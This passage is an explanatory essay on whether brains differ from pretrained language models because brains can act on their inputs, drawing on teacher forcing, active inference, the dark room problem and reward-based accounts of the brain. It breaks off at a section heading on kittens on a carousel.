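# Active and passive prediction: do brains differ from pretrained language models because they act on their inputs?

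## What is the claimed difference between brains and pretrained language models?

Brains and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, both learn by predicting what comes next and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. The claimed difference is that a brain can also act and so change what it will sense, while a language model cannot change the text it learns from during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training.

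The claimed difference is that a brain can use its body to change what it senses next, whereas a language model's predictions during pretraining have no effect on its next input. A person who wonders whether a noise came from the kitchen can go and look. A model that puts a high probability on the wrong word still receives the right word next, just as it would have after a perfect prediction. The claim comes up in arguments about how alike the two are. Critics of AI often describe language models as machines that merely guess the next word, and defenders answer that the human brain is also a prediction machine, according to a prominent family of theories. Someone can accept both descriptions and still point to this difference. How much it matters depends on the details of how each learns.

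### How a language model learns in pretraining

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe such a model as a system that assigns a probability to every token that might follow a given text. In their example, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is limited to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps for each new token.

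Pretraining uses the same probabilities but does not draw a word from them. The passage already contains the next word, so the training procedure looks up the probability p that the model gave it. The score is the word's surprisal, −log p. With natural logarithms, the surprisal is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. Jurafsky and Martin derive this score from cross-entropy, a general measure of how far a predicted distribution lies from the correct one. In running text, the correct distribution puts all its weight on the actual next word, so only that word's term remains in the sum.

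Pretraining then minimises the average surprisal over a very large body of text:

L(θ) = E_{x∼D} [ −log p_θ(x) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions; x is a piece of text; D is the distribution of texts from which the training data come, mostly web pages; and E is the average over that distribution. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The weights appear only in p_θ, so changing them changes the predictions but not D. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), a study of text generation, uses separate symbols for the distribution of real text, P_D, and the distribution that the trained model produces, P_M.

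A standard identity from information theory splits the loss into two parts, L(θ) = H(D) + KL(D‖p_θ). The first part, the entropy of D, is the surprisal that even a perfect predictor would incur, because text is partly unpredictable. The second measures how far the model falls short of that perfect predictor. Pretraining can shrink only the second, because nothing the model does makes the text easier to predict.

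For example, suppose one training step uses the sentence "The cat slept on the piano all day", and each word is one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Text the model receives | Its most probable next word | True next word | Probability it gave the true word | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept | on (0.50) | on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The cat slept on | the (0.80) | the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
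| The cat slept on the | sofa (0.40) | piano | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The cat slept on the piano | and (0.30) | all | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The cat slept on the piano all | day (0.60) | day | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The average surprisal over the five predictions is 1.67, and "piano" alone accounts for more than half of the total. The training procedure then calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model later processes the same passage, it might give "piano" a probability of 0.02, which would lower the word's surprisal to 3.91.

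The fourth row matters most for the comparison with brains, because it starts from "piano" even though the model gave "sofa" the highest probability in the third row. A program generating text from the model might well have drawn "sofa", and the passage would then have continued with a cat on a sofa. In pretraining, a wrong guess changes the weights but not the word the model receives next. The usual kind of network computes all five predictions in one pass, which is possible only because the sentence fixes every row's input beforehand.

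Researchers call this teacher forcing, a method that *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989). Jurafsky and Martin explain that after each position "we ignore what the model predicted for the next word" and supply the correct text instead. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) notes that this practice follows from the aim of making real text probable together with the chain rule of probability. By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it in that text. Maximising this product therefore requires feeding the model real prefixes.

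Teacher forcing causes a problem when the model writes on its own, because it must then continue from its own words, including its mistakes, which it never had to do in training. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes an example from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in which a model learns to write out a route through a network of points. The first step is hard because choosing it well requires working out the rest of the route. The later steps are easy given the correct earlier steps, which teacher forcing always supplies. The model therefore does well on most of the route without learning to plan, and the training signal from the first step is too weak to correct this. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this effect after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people around him. When the model writes on its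 own, it gets the first step wrong, and more errors follow.

Such errors may not accumulate badly in ordinary prose, since *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* raises the possibility that a model can recover after a poor start. There are also partial remedies, such as scheduled sampling (Bengio and colleagues, 2015), which mixes some of the model's own guesses into the text it receives during training. Even then, the target word comes from the data, so a model that receives its own "sofa" still has to predict "all". Exposure bias is therefore narrower than the inability to act. It concerns whether a model has received its own words as input during training, whereas an acting system changes the source of its inputs.

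### The brain as a predictor

The corresponding idea about the brain is predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. Andy Clark's influential *Whatever next* (2013) calls brains "essentially prediction machines". In the usual account, which *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* gives in brief, higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, where they damp the response to input that matches. The mismatch, called the prediction error, travels back up, and the higher areas revise their picture of what caused the input. *Narrative as active inference* stresses that this is efficient, because correctly predicted sensations need no further processing. Over time, the errors improve the brain's generative model, an internal model that can produce, and so predict, the input the brain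 receives. In these theories, as in pretraining, learning needs no teacher. Jurafsky and Martin call pretraining self-supervised because the order of the words supplies the right answers, and *Brain-AI convergence*, a review that compares the two kinds of system, describes the neocortex as acquiring its model of the world through unsupervised learning from prediction errors.

The evidence for learning by prediction is stronger for language models than for brains. Engineers specify the pretraining loss, whereas predictive processing is a theory of the brain, and its neural details are still in dispute. Wang, Audette and colleagues (2026), in *Desegregation of neuronal predictive processing*, studied how predictive representations emerge in recurrent networks, in which units feed back on one another. Their results went against earlier proposals that specialised cell types handle stimuli and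 prediction errors separately. Predictive processing may be right in outline even if it is wrong about much of the neural wiring, and the comparison with language models depends only on the outline.

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, compares brains with language models for a general audience. It takes up a dispute from Kelsey Piper's column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, which objected to describing current chatbots as next-word predictors because prediction is only one stage of their training. Piper gave GPT-2, an old model that had only been pretrained, the words "who was the president in 1880". It named nobody and continued with an invented sentence about a president who resigned under fire. Modern assistants answer the question because their makers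 trained them further.

Alexander responds to the critics by arguing that people are predictors too. Evolution could not write everything useful into the genome, so it produced learning algorithms. He says the most powerful of these adjusts the brain towards whatever would best have predicted the next piece of sensory input. AI companies were in a similar position and settled on next-token prediction. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but nobody doing a sum feels that they are predicting anything. He argues that the same is true of a model's internal workings. When researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, they found that it rotates helical structures in a six-dimensional space, which looks nothing like looking up which word tends to follow which. In his view, people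 who call a system "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped it with what it does.

He calls next-sense-datum prediction "a very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token prediction, and the claim about action concerns the "not exact" part. He allows that brains and models will differ algorithmically, perhaps in some important ways, and attributes this to the particular prediction tasks on which each was trained. His own example shows one difference. When a person meets a tiger, the best way to predict the pounce, the roar and the pain is to know about tigers. But the brain can also make the person run, and if they reach a door in time, the next sense-data will be of a closed door. A language model's weights, however they are set, don't change the text it is trained to predict.

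In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) report the view of the neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues that brains and generative AI both rely on generative models but acquire them in fundamentally different ways. Living organisms learn theirs by engaging with the environment for their own purposes and predicting the results. On this view, that gives them a core understanding, and a sense that things matter, on which later knowledge can build. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the difference is so deep, and think it may mostly disappear as the loop between a model's actions and its observations tightens. But to convey how odd a model's situation is during pretraining, they ask the reader to imagine that all sensory input consisted of overheard conversations, switching every few minutes to other speakers in other years. The listener cannot ask questions. She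 also differs from an ordinary person in having no fixed place or time from which to listen, and being able to speak would not by itself change that.

### Influence, feedback and credit

For a system that learns by prediction, "acting on one's inputs" can mean three things that don't always occur together. Influence means that the system's outputs change its later inputs. Feedback means that the system actually receives those changed inputs. Credit means that learning strengthens outputs because of their effect on later inputs.

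A person can affect a stream of text without getting feedback from it. For example, a man who writes to the newspaper he reads and then emigrates may change what it prints for weeks without ever seeing a copy. Feedback can also occur without credit. A teacher hears her chalk squeak on the blackboard, but for years the squeak doesn't change how she holds the chalk. If she shifts her grip one day and keeps the new grip because it is quieter, she has affected what she hears, and there is both feedback and credit.

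For pretraining all three are no. The model's prediction has no influence on the next token, since the text contained that token before training began. There are then no changed inputs to receive, and teacher forcing withholds even the model's own guesses. Credit fails as well, and the mathematics shows where it would have to enter. Suppose that the distribution of the data did depend on the weights, so that D became D_θ. By the product rule, the gradient of the loss, which tells the training procedure how to change the weights, would have two terms:

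∇L(θ) = Σ_x D_θ(x) · ∇[−log p_θ(x)] + Σ_x ∇D_θ(x) · [−log p_θ(x)]

The first term improves predictions on the current data. The second changes the weights to make easily predicted data more common. In pretraining D is fixed, so ∇D is zero and the second term vanishes. Pretraining therefore cannot reward a prediction for its consequences.

Learning does, however, favor internal processing at one position that helps the model predict a later word. When the model processes "The cat slept on the piano all", its internal states at the earlier words feed into the prediction of "day", and the error on "day" helps to shape how the model processes those earlier words. This better prepares the model for a text that stays the same, and the words it predicts, such as "sofa", are not part of its input.

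The three answers hold for pretraining and for some of the training that follows it. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. The second, instruction tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining on a collection of instructions with suitable responses. The third trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. The answers change when this stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs produce the data and a reward signal determines which of them to strengthen. They may also change when a trained model goes into use, and when the web pages in the training data include text written by earlier models, though in that case one model influences another over months or years.

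### A weak and a strong version of the claim

The claimed difference between brains and pretrained language models has a weak and a strong version, which are often confused. In the weak version, a brain's actions determine which data it gets. For example, turning the eyes left brings the left side of the room into view, and a baby who drops a spoon hears it land. In the strong version, the brain acts in order to reduce prediction error, so the same quantity drives both its learning and its movements.

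The weak version is almost certainly true, and would be even if predictive processing turned out to be wrong. Of the three questions, it implies a yes for brains on influence and on feedback. It fits well with the theory that *Brain-AI convergence* describes of the cerebellum, a region long studied for its part in controlling movement. On that theory, the cerebellum uses current sensory input and the brain's outgoing motor commands to predict the sensations that will follow, and this prediction stands in for the real feedback, which arrives late. Such a predictor learns what its own body's movements will do, whereas the sentence about the cat has no counterpart to a motor command. But the weak version explains little without a further claim. A camera on a motor that turns at random also determines its own pictures, and nobody would credit it with understanding for that reason. The further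 claim, which has to be shown, is that learning from data one has brought about gives a learner something that it could not get, or could get only slowly, by watching.

The strong version claims more and is much more contentious. Its best-known form is active inference, the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce the same quantity. Kulveit and colleagues present this shared objective as a basic tenet of the theory. A system can reduce a mismatch between prediction and input by changing either one. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can come to expect a cold room or turn up the heating. Pretraining changes only the model's predictions. In the notation above, the strong version claims that brains work to reduce both parts of the loss, the predictor's shortfall and the unpredictability of the data.

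Active inference differs from predictive processing, though *A tale of two densities* argues that the literature has confused the two and misrepresented active inference's central constructs as a result. Predictive processing in its plainer forms explains how a brain makes sense of its input. Someone can accept all of it and still think that people walk to the kitchen because they are hungry, rather than to reduce prediction error. On that view, the brain still learns from the results of its actions, since animals repeat actions that brought food, but food reinforces those actions and prediction error has no special role.

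The two versions therefore need different evidence. Anyone who relies on the weak version has to show that controlling one's data improves learning, and has to account for language models that begin to receive data their own outputs produced. The strong version needs evidence about why brains act at all. If the strong version is false, a pretrained model and an animal differ in both their objectives and their ability to act, because the model is trained only to reduce prediction error and cannot act to reduce it, while the animal acts for other reasons.

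## Do brains act in order to reduce prediction error?

The strong claim that brains act in order to reduce prediction error comes from active inference, and the argument for it starts with survival rather than learning. A fish out of water is in a state that is very rare for fish, and it will soon die if it stays there. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, argue more generally that an organism survives only while it stays within the narrow range of states typical of its kind, so it has to avoid states that are improbable for it. This improbability is measured as surprisal, the same quantity that pretraining minimises for words. Karl Friston, the British neuroscientist who developed the theory, and his co-workers conclude that everything an organism does, including perceiving and moving, serves to keep its surprisal low.

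### Free energy and the two ways to lower it

An organism cannot calculate its surprisal directly. Its generative model has two parts. A prior, P(z), gives the probability of each hidden state z of the body or the world, and a likelihood, P(s|z), gives the probability of a sensation s in each of those states. The surprisal of the sensation is −ln P(s). To find P(s), the brain would have to add up P(s|z)P(z) over every possible state of the world, and Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls that sum obviously intractable. So the theory gives the brain a guess about the hidden state, Q(z), and a quantity that it can calculate from the guess:

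F = E_Q[ ln Q(z) − ln P(s, z) ] = KL( Q(z) ‖ P(z|s) ) − ln P(s)

This is the free energy, F. The KL term measures how far the guess is from the best conclusion the sensation allows. It is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal, which is why *A tale of two densities* describes free energy as an upper bound on surprisal.

A brain can lower F through perception, which improves its guess and so shrinks the KL term. This doesn't change −ln P(s), because the sensation has already arrived. To lower −ln P(s) without changing the model, the brain has to act to bring about a different sensation. Learning is slower and changes the model P itself, much as pretraining changes a language model's weights.

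Suppose a person's generative model expects a body temperature of 37 °C and the body's sensors report 35 °C. Let μ be the temperature that the brain believes the body has, and let the expectation and the sensor reading both have a variance of 1. Leaving out a constant, the free energy is then

F = (s − μ)²/2 + (μ − 37)²/2

The first term penalises a belief that disagrees with the sensors, and the second penalises a belief that disagrees with the expectation.

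| | Sensed (s) | Believed (μ) | (s − μ)²/2 | (μ − 37)²/2 | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After revising the belief | 35 | 36 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After acting | 37 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best belief is 36, halfway between the reading and the expectation, because the two are equally reliable. Free energy is then 1, which is the surprisal of a reading of 35 under this model, again without the constant, and revising the belief cannot lower it further. If the person shivers or goes indoors, the reading rises and the belief rises with it, until both reach 37 and free energy is 0. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* writes the rule for action as da/dt = −∂F/∂a, so action changes in the direction that lowers free energy. Moving a muscle does not directly change a belief, so action can lower F only by changing the reading, s. In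 the example, when the belief is 36 and the reading is 35, action lowers F by warming the body.

How much a person can gain by acting depends on the variances. If the sensor's variance is 1 and the expectation's is v, the free energy left after the best revision of the belief is (s − 37)²/(2(1 + v)). When s = 35 and the expectation is loose, with v = 100, only 0.02 is left, so the person gains little by warming up. When the expectation is tight, with v = 0.01, 1.98 is left, and the person has to warm up to reduce it much further. Active inference theorists call the inverse of the variance "precision", and much of their account of motivation depends on it, because they treat a goal as a very precise expectation.

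The expected temperature of 37°C is an unusual prediction, because a model that learned only from its readings would come to expect 35°C after a few weeks at 35°C. According to Kenny, organisms and language models both predict what comes next, but a language model draws on the preceding text and the statistics of language, while an organism also draws on a requirement that its future sensations be typical of the state its body must maintain. The account of movement in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) centres on the equivalence of the preferred state and the predicted state. A language model in pretraining has no equivalent of the expected 37°C, since all its expectations come from text.

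### Movement as a fulfilled prediction

Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of how the limb will feel. On the usual view, it works out which muscles should contract and sends them commands. Sensors in the muscles signal the muscles' length and how fast it is changing, and neurons in the spinal cord compare this signal with the prediction. A mismatch excites the motor neurons, and the muscle contracts until the signal matches the prediction. The same circuit produces the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor's hammer taps the tendon below the knee, it stretches the muscle, the sensors signal a length that the brain did not predict, and the leg kicks, which restores the length. On this account, the brain produces a deliberate kick by changing the prediction, and the reflex moves the leg to match it.

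The brain could also resolve a mismatch between a predicted kick and a motionless leg by accepting that the leg is still. *The Anatomy of Inference* lists both options, updating the expectation or moving the muscle. Adams and colleagues think that predictions about the muscles differ from others because reflexes fulfil them before higher areas can correct them. Parr and colleagues find some support for this in the anatomy of the primary motor cortex, which has few cells in layer 4, the layer that receives incoming signals in most other areas. One would expect few such cells if the spinal cord resolved most of these errors and sent little back.

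The main competitor to active inference is optimal control theory. In this theory, the brain uses an inverse model to convert a desired result into muscle commands, and a forward model to predict the resulting sensations from a copy of those commands. The conversion is hard because the right command depends on where the limb already is, and because the brain has to choose among possible movements by minimising a cost such as effort. In active inference, reflexes do the conversion, so the brain needs no inverse model, and expectations about how the limb will move replace the separate cost function.

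Adams and colleagues looked at the connections between brain areas for evidence of whether the motor cortex sends predictions or commands. In the visual system, connections that run up the hierarchy are concentrated and strong enough to drive the cells they reach, while connections that run down spread widely and mostly modulate activity. The motor cortex's outgoing connections should resemble the downward visual ones if they carry predictions, and the upward ones if they carry commands. The team compared where the connections start and end, how far they spread and how they affect their targets, and on nearly every test the motor connections resembled the downward visual ones. The exception was the cortical layer they start in. Downward visual connections start mainly in the deep layers, whereas the motor ones start more often in the upper layers, although less so than the upward motor connections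 do.

They also cite Michael Graziano's experiments on monkeys. Stimulating a single point in the motor cortex activated the biceps or the triceps depending on how far the monkey had bent its arm, and half a second of stimulation brought the arm to the same place from any starting position. A fixed command to a muscle would not produce these results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the method is controversial, because such long stimulation is unnatural and may override the brain's normal activity.

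I think these findings make it fairly likely that the motor cortex specifies where a movement should end up. They are weaker evidence that the specification is a prediction. Threshold control theory, a rival that Adams and colleagues discuss, relies on the same reflexes, but in it the brain only sets the muscle length at which the reflex begins to act. We don't have to call that setting a prediction, or a departure from it a prediction error. The clinical evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Patients who have lost the sense of where their limbs are may make slow, writhing movements when they close their eyes, and Parr and colleagues suggest that unchecked predictions are reaching the muscles. Damage to the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord makes reflexes overactive, which Parr and colleagues attribute to excessive precision, whereas threshold theorists explain stiffness after a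 stroke by a lowered threshold.

### Looking for information

Correcting a present mismatch is not enough for an animal that plans. To compare futures, the generative model needs a further part that describes how hidden states change with the animal's actions. The animal can then predict the results of each policy, meaning a possible sequence of actions, and choose between policies by their expected free energy. One common form is

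G(policy) = −E[ information gained about z ] − E[ ln P(s|C) ]

where P(s|C) is the probability of a sensation according to the animal's preferences, C, and lower scores are better. So a policy scores well if it is likely to bring preferred sensations, or to teach the animal something about the state of the world.

Eye movements show why the information term matters. Suppose a viewer has seen a scene only as a blur and thinks it equally likely to be a farm or a zoo. She can look at the sky, which is the same in both, or at the animal in the middle, which will turn out to be a cow or a giraffe. She would learn which scene it is by looking at the animal, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and would learn nothing by looking at the sky. If she has no preference about what she sees, the animal has the lower expected free energy by 0.69 nats, and her eyes go there. A viewer who wanted only to minimise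 the surprisal of her next sensation would look at the sky, because she already knows what she would see there. Its surprisal is 0, while either animal would have a surprisal of 0.69 nats.

Preferences matter more in Pezzulo and colleagues' worked example, a memory task. A person fixes her eyes on a cross while a target appears to one side and vanishes. After a delay, a signal cues her to look where the target was. Their model tracks the direction of gaze, the target's location and the stage of the task. It includes a preference for feedback that the response was correct, and this preference prompts the eye movement to the remembered place. The eyes then move in the same way as a limb. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* proposes that the brain predicts the muscle sensations of the new gaze direction and reflexes make the prediction true.

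Expected free energy complicates the claim that one quantity drives both perception and action because, as Pezzulo and colleagues say, it is distinct from the free energy that perception minimises. Kenny notes that the free energy principle, Friston's general statement that organisms minimise free energy, does not precisely define expected free energy, and he argues that active inference does not need it. He replaces both quantities with a single measure of divergence between an agent's approximate beliefs and its model. This measure equals ordinary free energy for perception and differs from one version of expected free energy by an entropy term. If that works, it restores the single objective. For now, the theory's supporters agree more firmly that one principle covers perception and action than they do on the formula for action.

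### The dark room

The best-known objection to active inference is that a creature trying to minimise prediction error should find a dark, silent, unchanging room and stay there, because it would find almost nothing there to mispredict. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) treats this as a puzzle that critics kept raising, and presents it as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The dispute is over whether the theory can explain why people don't want to live in such rooms.

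Hunger would not give an agent that only minimizes prediction error a reason to leave a dark room. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets worse and then one dies.

Friston's main reply is that organisms come with expectations built in. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the long-run unpredictability of an agent's states, H[S], from their unpredictability relative to its generative model m, H[S|m]. H[S] is low in a dark room. But evolution and experience have given people a model that expects food, warmth and light, and being shut in the dark is very surprising to someone with that model. Likewise, in the temperature example, a reading stuck at 35 is perfectly steady, yet its free energy never falls below 1 because the model expects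 37. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook on the theory, finds this convincing and adds that some animals do prefer caves, as one would expect if evolution gave them a different model. He also reports Friston's remark that the first thing anyone does in a dark room is turn on the light, a behavior that the information term explains.

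The reply does give a minimiser of prediction error a reason to leave the room, but Sun and Firestone object that the same kind of reply could explain any behaviour. One could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with B.F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them are reinforcing themselves, and Noam Chomsky objected that reinforcement in that sense explains nothing. Sun and Firestone also ask why a thirsty person should drink when it would be easier to stop expecting to drink. People who are fasting, or who learn that the water is unsafe, do seem to revise that expectation, which counts against the answer that it cannot be revised.

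Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that the more precise expectations win. Some homeostatic expectations are precise from birth, habits become precise through repetition, and people take on others from parents and peers. Their ranking isn't fixed, so a hunger striker's expectation of holding out can presumably outweigh the expectation of food. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue instead that an agent that minimises free energy over long sequences will accept surprises now to predict better later, so exploration follows from the mathematics without a special drive.

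In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond to these replies with some awkward cases. Most people would still leave the dark room if it had an intravenous drip and a thermostat that met their every bodily expectation. A defender of the theory could add expectations of friends and mountain walks, but these would be the person's ordinary desires under another name. Reducing prediction error in the long term doesn't explain why a terminally ill patient finally takes an exciting trip. People also often try to falsify their own predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may carry less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If people acted to fulfill their predictions, the expectation should make the drinking more likely, and the friends, who now expect it too, should encourage it.

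That last case seems to me the most damaging, because on this theory forecasts and targets are the same thing, and here they differ. The person forecasts that they will overdrink but has a target of not doing so, and acts on the target. A defender could say that only the precise expectations low in the hierarchy drive action, and that a spoken forecast is something else. That may be right, but then the "prediction" in prediction error doesn't mean what it means for a language model.

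I think the reply from built-in expectations makes the general theory hard to refute. For any stable pattern of behaviour, a modeller can collect the sensations it produces and write a generative model that expects them. Under that model, the behaviour minimises surprisal. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows how much depends on the modeller's assumptions. An agent without preferences minimises free energy when its beliefs fit the environment, but an agent with preferences must also get what it prefers. Supporters partly accept the point. Sun and Firestone quote Seth and colleagues as calling the free energy principle a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

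Particular models built within the framework can be shown to be wrong if their expectations are set independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. For example, physiologists can measure the temperature a body maintains without any theory of why people put on coats. Adams and colleagues' survey of connections was a test because the motor pathways could have looked like carriers of commands. Seth and colleagues say that the different versions of free energy predict different ways of leaving a dark room, and that experiments could tell them apart. *The Problems with Prediction* argues that as the theory's scope widens, it has more to draw on in specifying which environment an organism should seek, but it becomes harder to say how a brain carries this out.

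### Learning from prediction error, acting for reward

A simpler answer to the dark room problem is that people don't mind prediction error very much. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, distinguishes learning by prediction, in which errors change the connections in the brain, from wanting to predict well, which would be a motive that affects what a person decides to do. He regards it as settled that the neocortex learns by prediction, but doubts that there is any general motive to reduce prediction error. People dislike being confused, but they also seek out novelty and avoid dark rooms.

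An essay in the magazine Asterisk sets out the larger theory that Byrnes has built around this idea. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem (mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) and a steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem). The learning subsystem starts out nearly useless and builds a model of the world, along with plans and estimates of how well they will work. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and supplies rewards for food and warmth, but also for play, exploration and company. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react, so an innate reaction such as shame can become linked to a learned idea such as "a scientist I admire". On this account, a person leaves the dark room because they are hungry, bored or lonely, and evolution made those states unpleasant.

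Dopamine is the best-known evidence for the reward part of this picture. In the standard reinforcement-learning account, an animal keeps an estimate V of the reward it can expect from each situation, and dopamine neurons report the error in that estimate:

δ = r + γV(z′) − V(z)

Here r is the reward just received, z and z′ are the situations before and after, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The *Asterisk* essay says that some dopamine responses closely parallel δ. Unlike sensory prediction error, δ has a sign and isn't affected by surprises that have no bearing on reward. It is positive when a monkey gets juice without warning and negative when the monkey expects juice and gets none. If a harmless light flashes unexpectedly, the sensory prediction error may be large while δ stays near zero. Learning makes V more accurate, which shrinks δ, but the animal chooses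 its actions to get more reward. If it acted only to keep δ at zero, it could settle for a meagre but regular diet.

Pezzulo and colleagues, who are active inference theorists, suggest that dopamine encodes the precision of policies, roughly the brain's confidence in its plans. Parr and colleagues apply this idea to Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons that project to the striatum die and movement becomes sparse, perhaps because patients lose confidence in any one plan. Regular cues such as stripes on the floor can restore some fluency, which they take as a sign of restored confidence in timing. The reward account directly explains why some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between expected and received juice. The confidence account could possibly explain this too, but less directly, because the juice would have to matter for the information it gives the animal about its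 plans.

It is harder to tell whether songbirds act to reduce prediction error. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons fire according to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. The *Asterisk* essay treats this as reinforcement learning with an internally generated reward. A proponent of active inference could say that the bird expects to hear the tutor's song and acts to make the expectation true. Both descriptions fit the practice, but the suppression fits more easily with a reward that the brain can turn on and off, although a change in precision could also produce it.

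The essay's writer, who is sympathetic to Byrnes's theory and has proposed related ideas since 2016, says that its details are far from validated and that its proposals about anatomy still need refining and testing. Innate rewards, like innate expectations, can also be added to a theory to fit whatever people do, such as a reward for climbing mountains to explain why people climb them. But proponents of the reward account say where the rewards come from, so others can look for them. Mouse studies have identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company, and fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to its own part of the fly's centre for associative learning. These findings show that innate, specialised teaching signals exist, but not that they account for everything people do.

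### Active predictive coding

A middle position links action closely to prediction but does not treat reducing prediction error as the purpose of action. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) describe this position, called active predictive coding, in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*. Rao helped propose the original predictive coding model of the cortex, an early form of predictive processing, in 1999. In the newer theory, every area of the cortex computes two functions. One predicts the next sensory state from the current state and an action. The other, the policy, picks an action suited to the current task. Each function's output is an input to the other, so the area can simulate a series of actions and their results before the animal moves.

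In Adams and colleagues' theory, the prediction is the motor signal, whereas in active predictive coding the policy chooses the action and the predictor receives a copy of that choice to predict the result. Because the policy and the predictor are separate, an animal can keep its model of the world when its goals change. For example, a mouse that knows a maze can use the same knowledge to find water when thirsty and to escape when frightened. Rao and colleagues report that this separation helped their models transfer knowledge from one task to another.

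They offer two kinds of biological evidence. First, every cortical area, including the primary visual cortex, receives sensory information and also sends outputs to older motor centres such as the superior colliculus. Second, large recordings in mice show that upcoming movements influence activity in almost the whole cortex. In one experiment, the researchers used calcium imaging to watch the entire cortex while mice either made a movement to the left or right or withheld one. Activity spread across the cortex before a movement began, but did not spread on trials without a movement. A decoder, a program that reads the animal's behaviour from its neural activity, could identify the coming movement 25 milliseconds in advance from most of the areas imaged.

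This is good evidence that action and perception mix early and widely in the brain, and evidence against the older view that sensory areas finish processing before motor areas start. But it doesn't favour one account of why animals act. We would expect such signals under active inference, because predictions of movement should spread through the hierarchy, and under optimal control, which needs copies of motor commands to predict sensations. They are compatible with Byrnes's theory as well. A decoder also shows only that an area contains information about the movement, and the area may make little use of it.

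### What the dispute means for the claim

The weak version of the claim holds on all three accounts, whatever dopamine encodes. All three also say that brains assign credit to actions, but they disagree about what the credit is for. In active inference it is for lower free energy, in Byrnes's account for reward, and in active predictive coding for success at the current task. None of them settles whether controlling one's data improves learning, which experiments comparing active and passive animals test more directly.

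The strong version of the claim needs active inference or something close to it, and I would not base a comparison between brains and language models on active inference. The reward account explains more naturally why people avoid dark rooms, and the best evidence for active inference, the anatomy of the motor system, is more about how movements happen than why. If Byrnes is right, reinforcement learning would put a model in a situation more like an animal's than predicting text does.

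Even if active inference is right, the objectives of brains and pretrained models are less similar than their shared vocabulary suggests. An organism's free energy contains expectations that experience cannot overwrite, such as a body temperature of 37 degrees, and these lead it to find a coat when it is cold. The pretraining loss contains no such expectations. If a language model somehow controlled a heater during pretraining, the loss would not favor 37 degrees over any other temperature that was equally easy to predict.

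## Do animals and people learn more when they control what they sense?

Comparing an active animal with an idle one cannot show whether controlling what they sense helps animals learn, because the active animal usually sees more as well. A kitten that explores a barn, for example, sees different things from one that stays in its box. Control and visual experience begin together in normal development. According to *Functional correlates of immediate early gene expression in mouse visual cortex*, a mouse can already move its eyes, head and body when its eyes first open, so it sees the effects of its own movements from the start.

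Researchers use a yoked design to separate the effect of controlling sensory input from the effect of its content. They pair two learners and let the actions of one determine what both sense. Both see the same images in the same order, so if only the active learner acquires a skill, the content of the images cannot explain the difference.

### Kittens on a carousel

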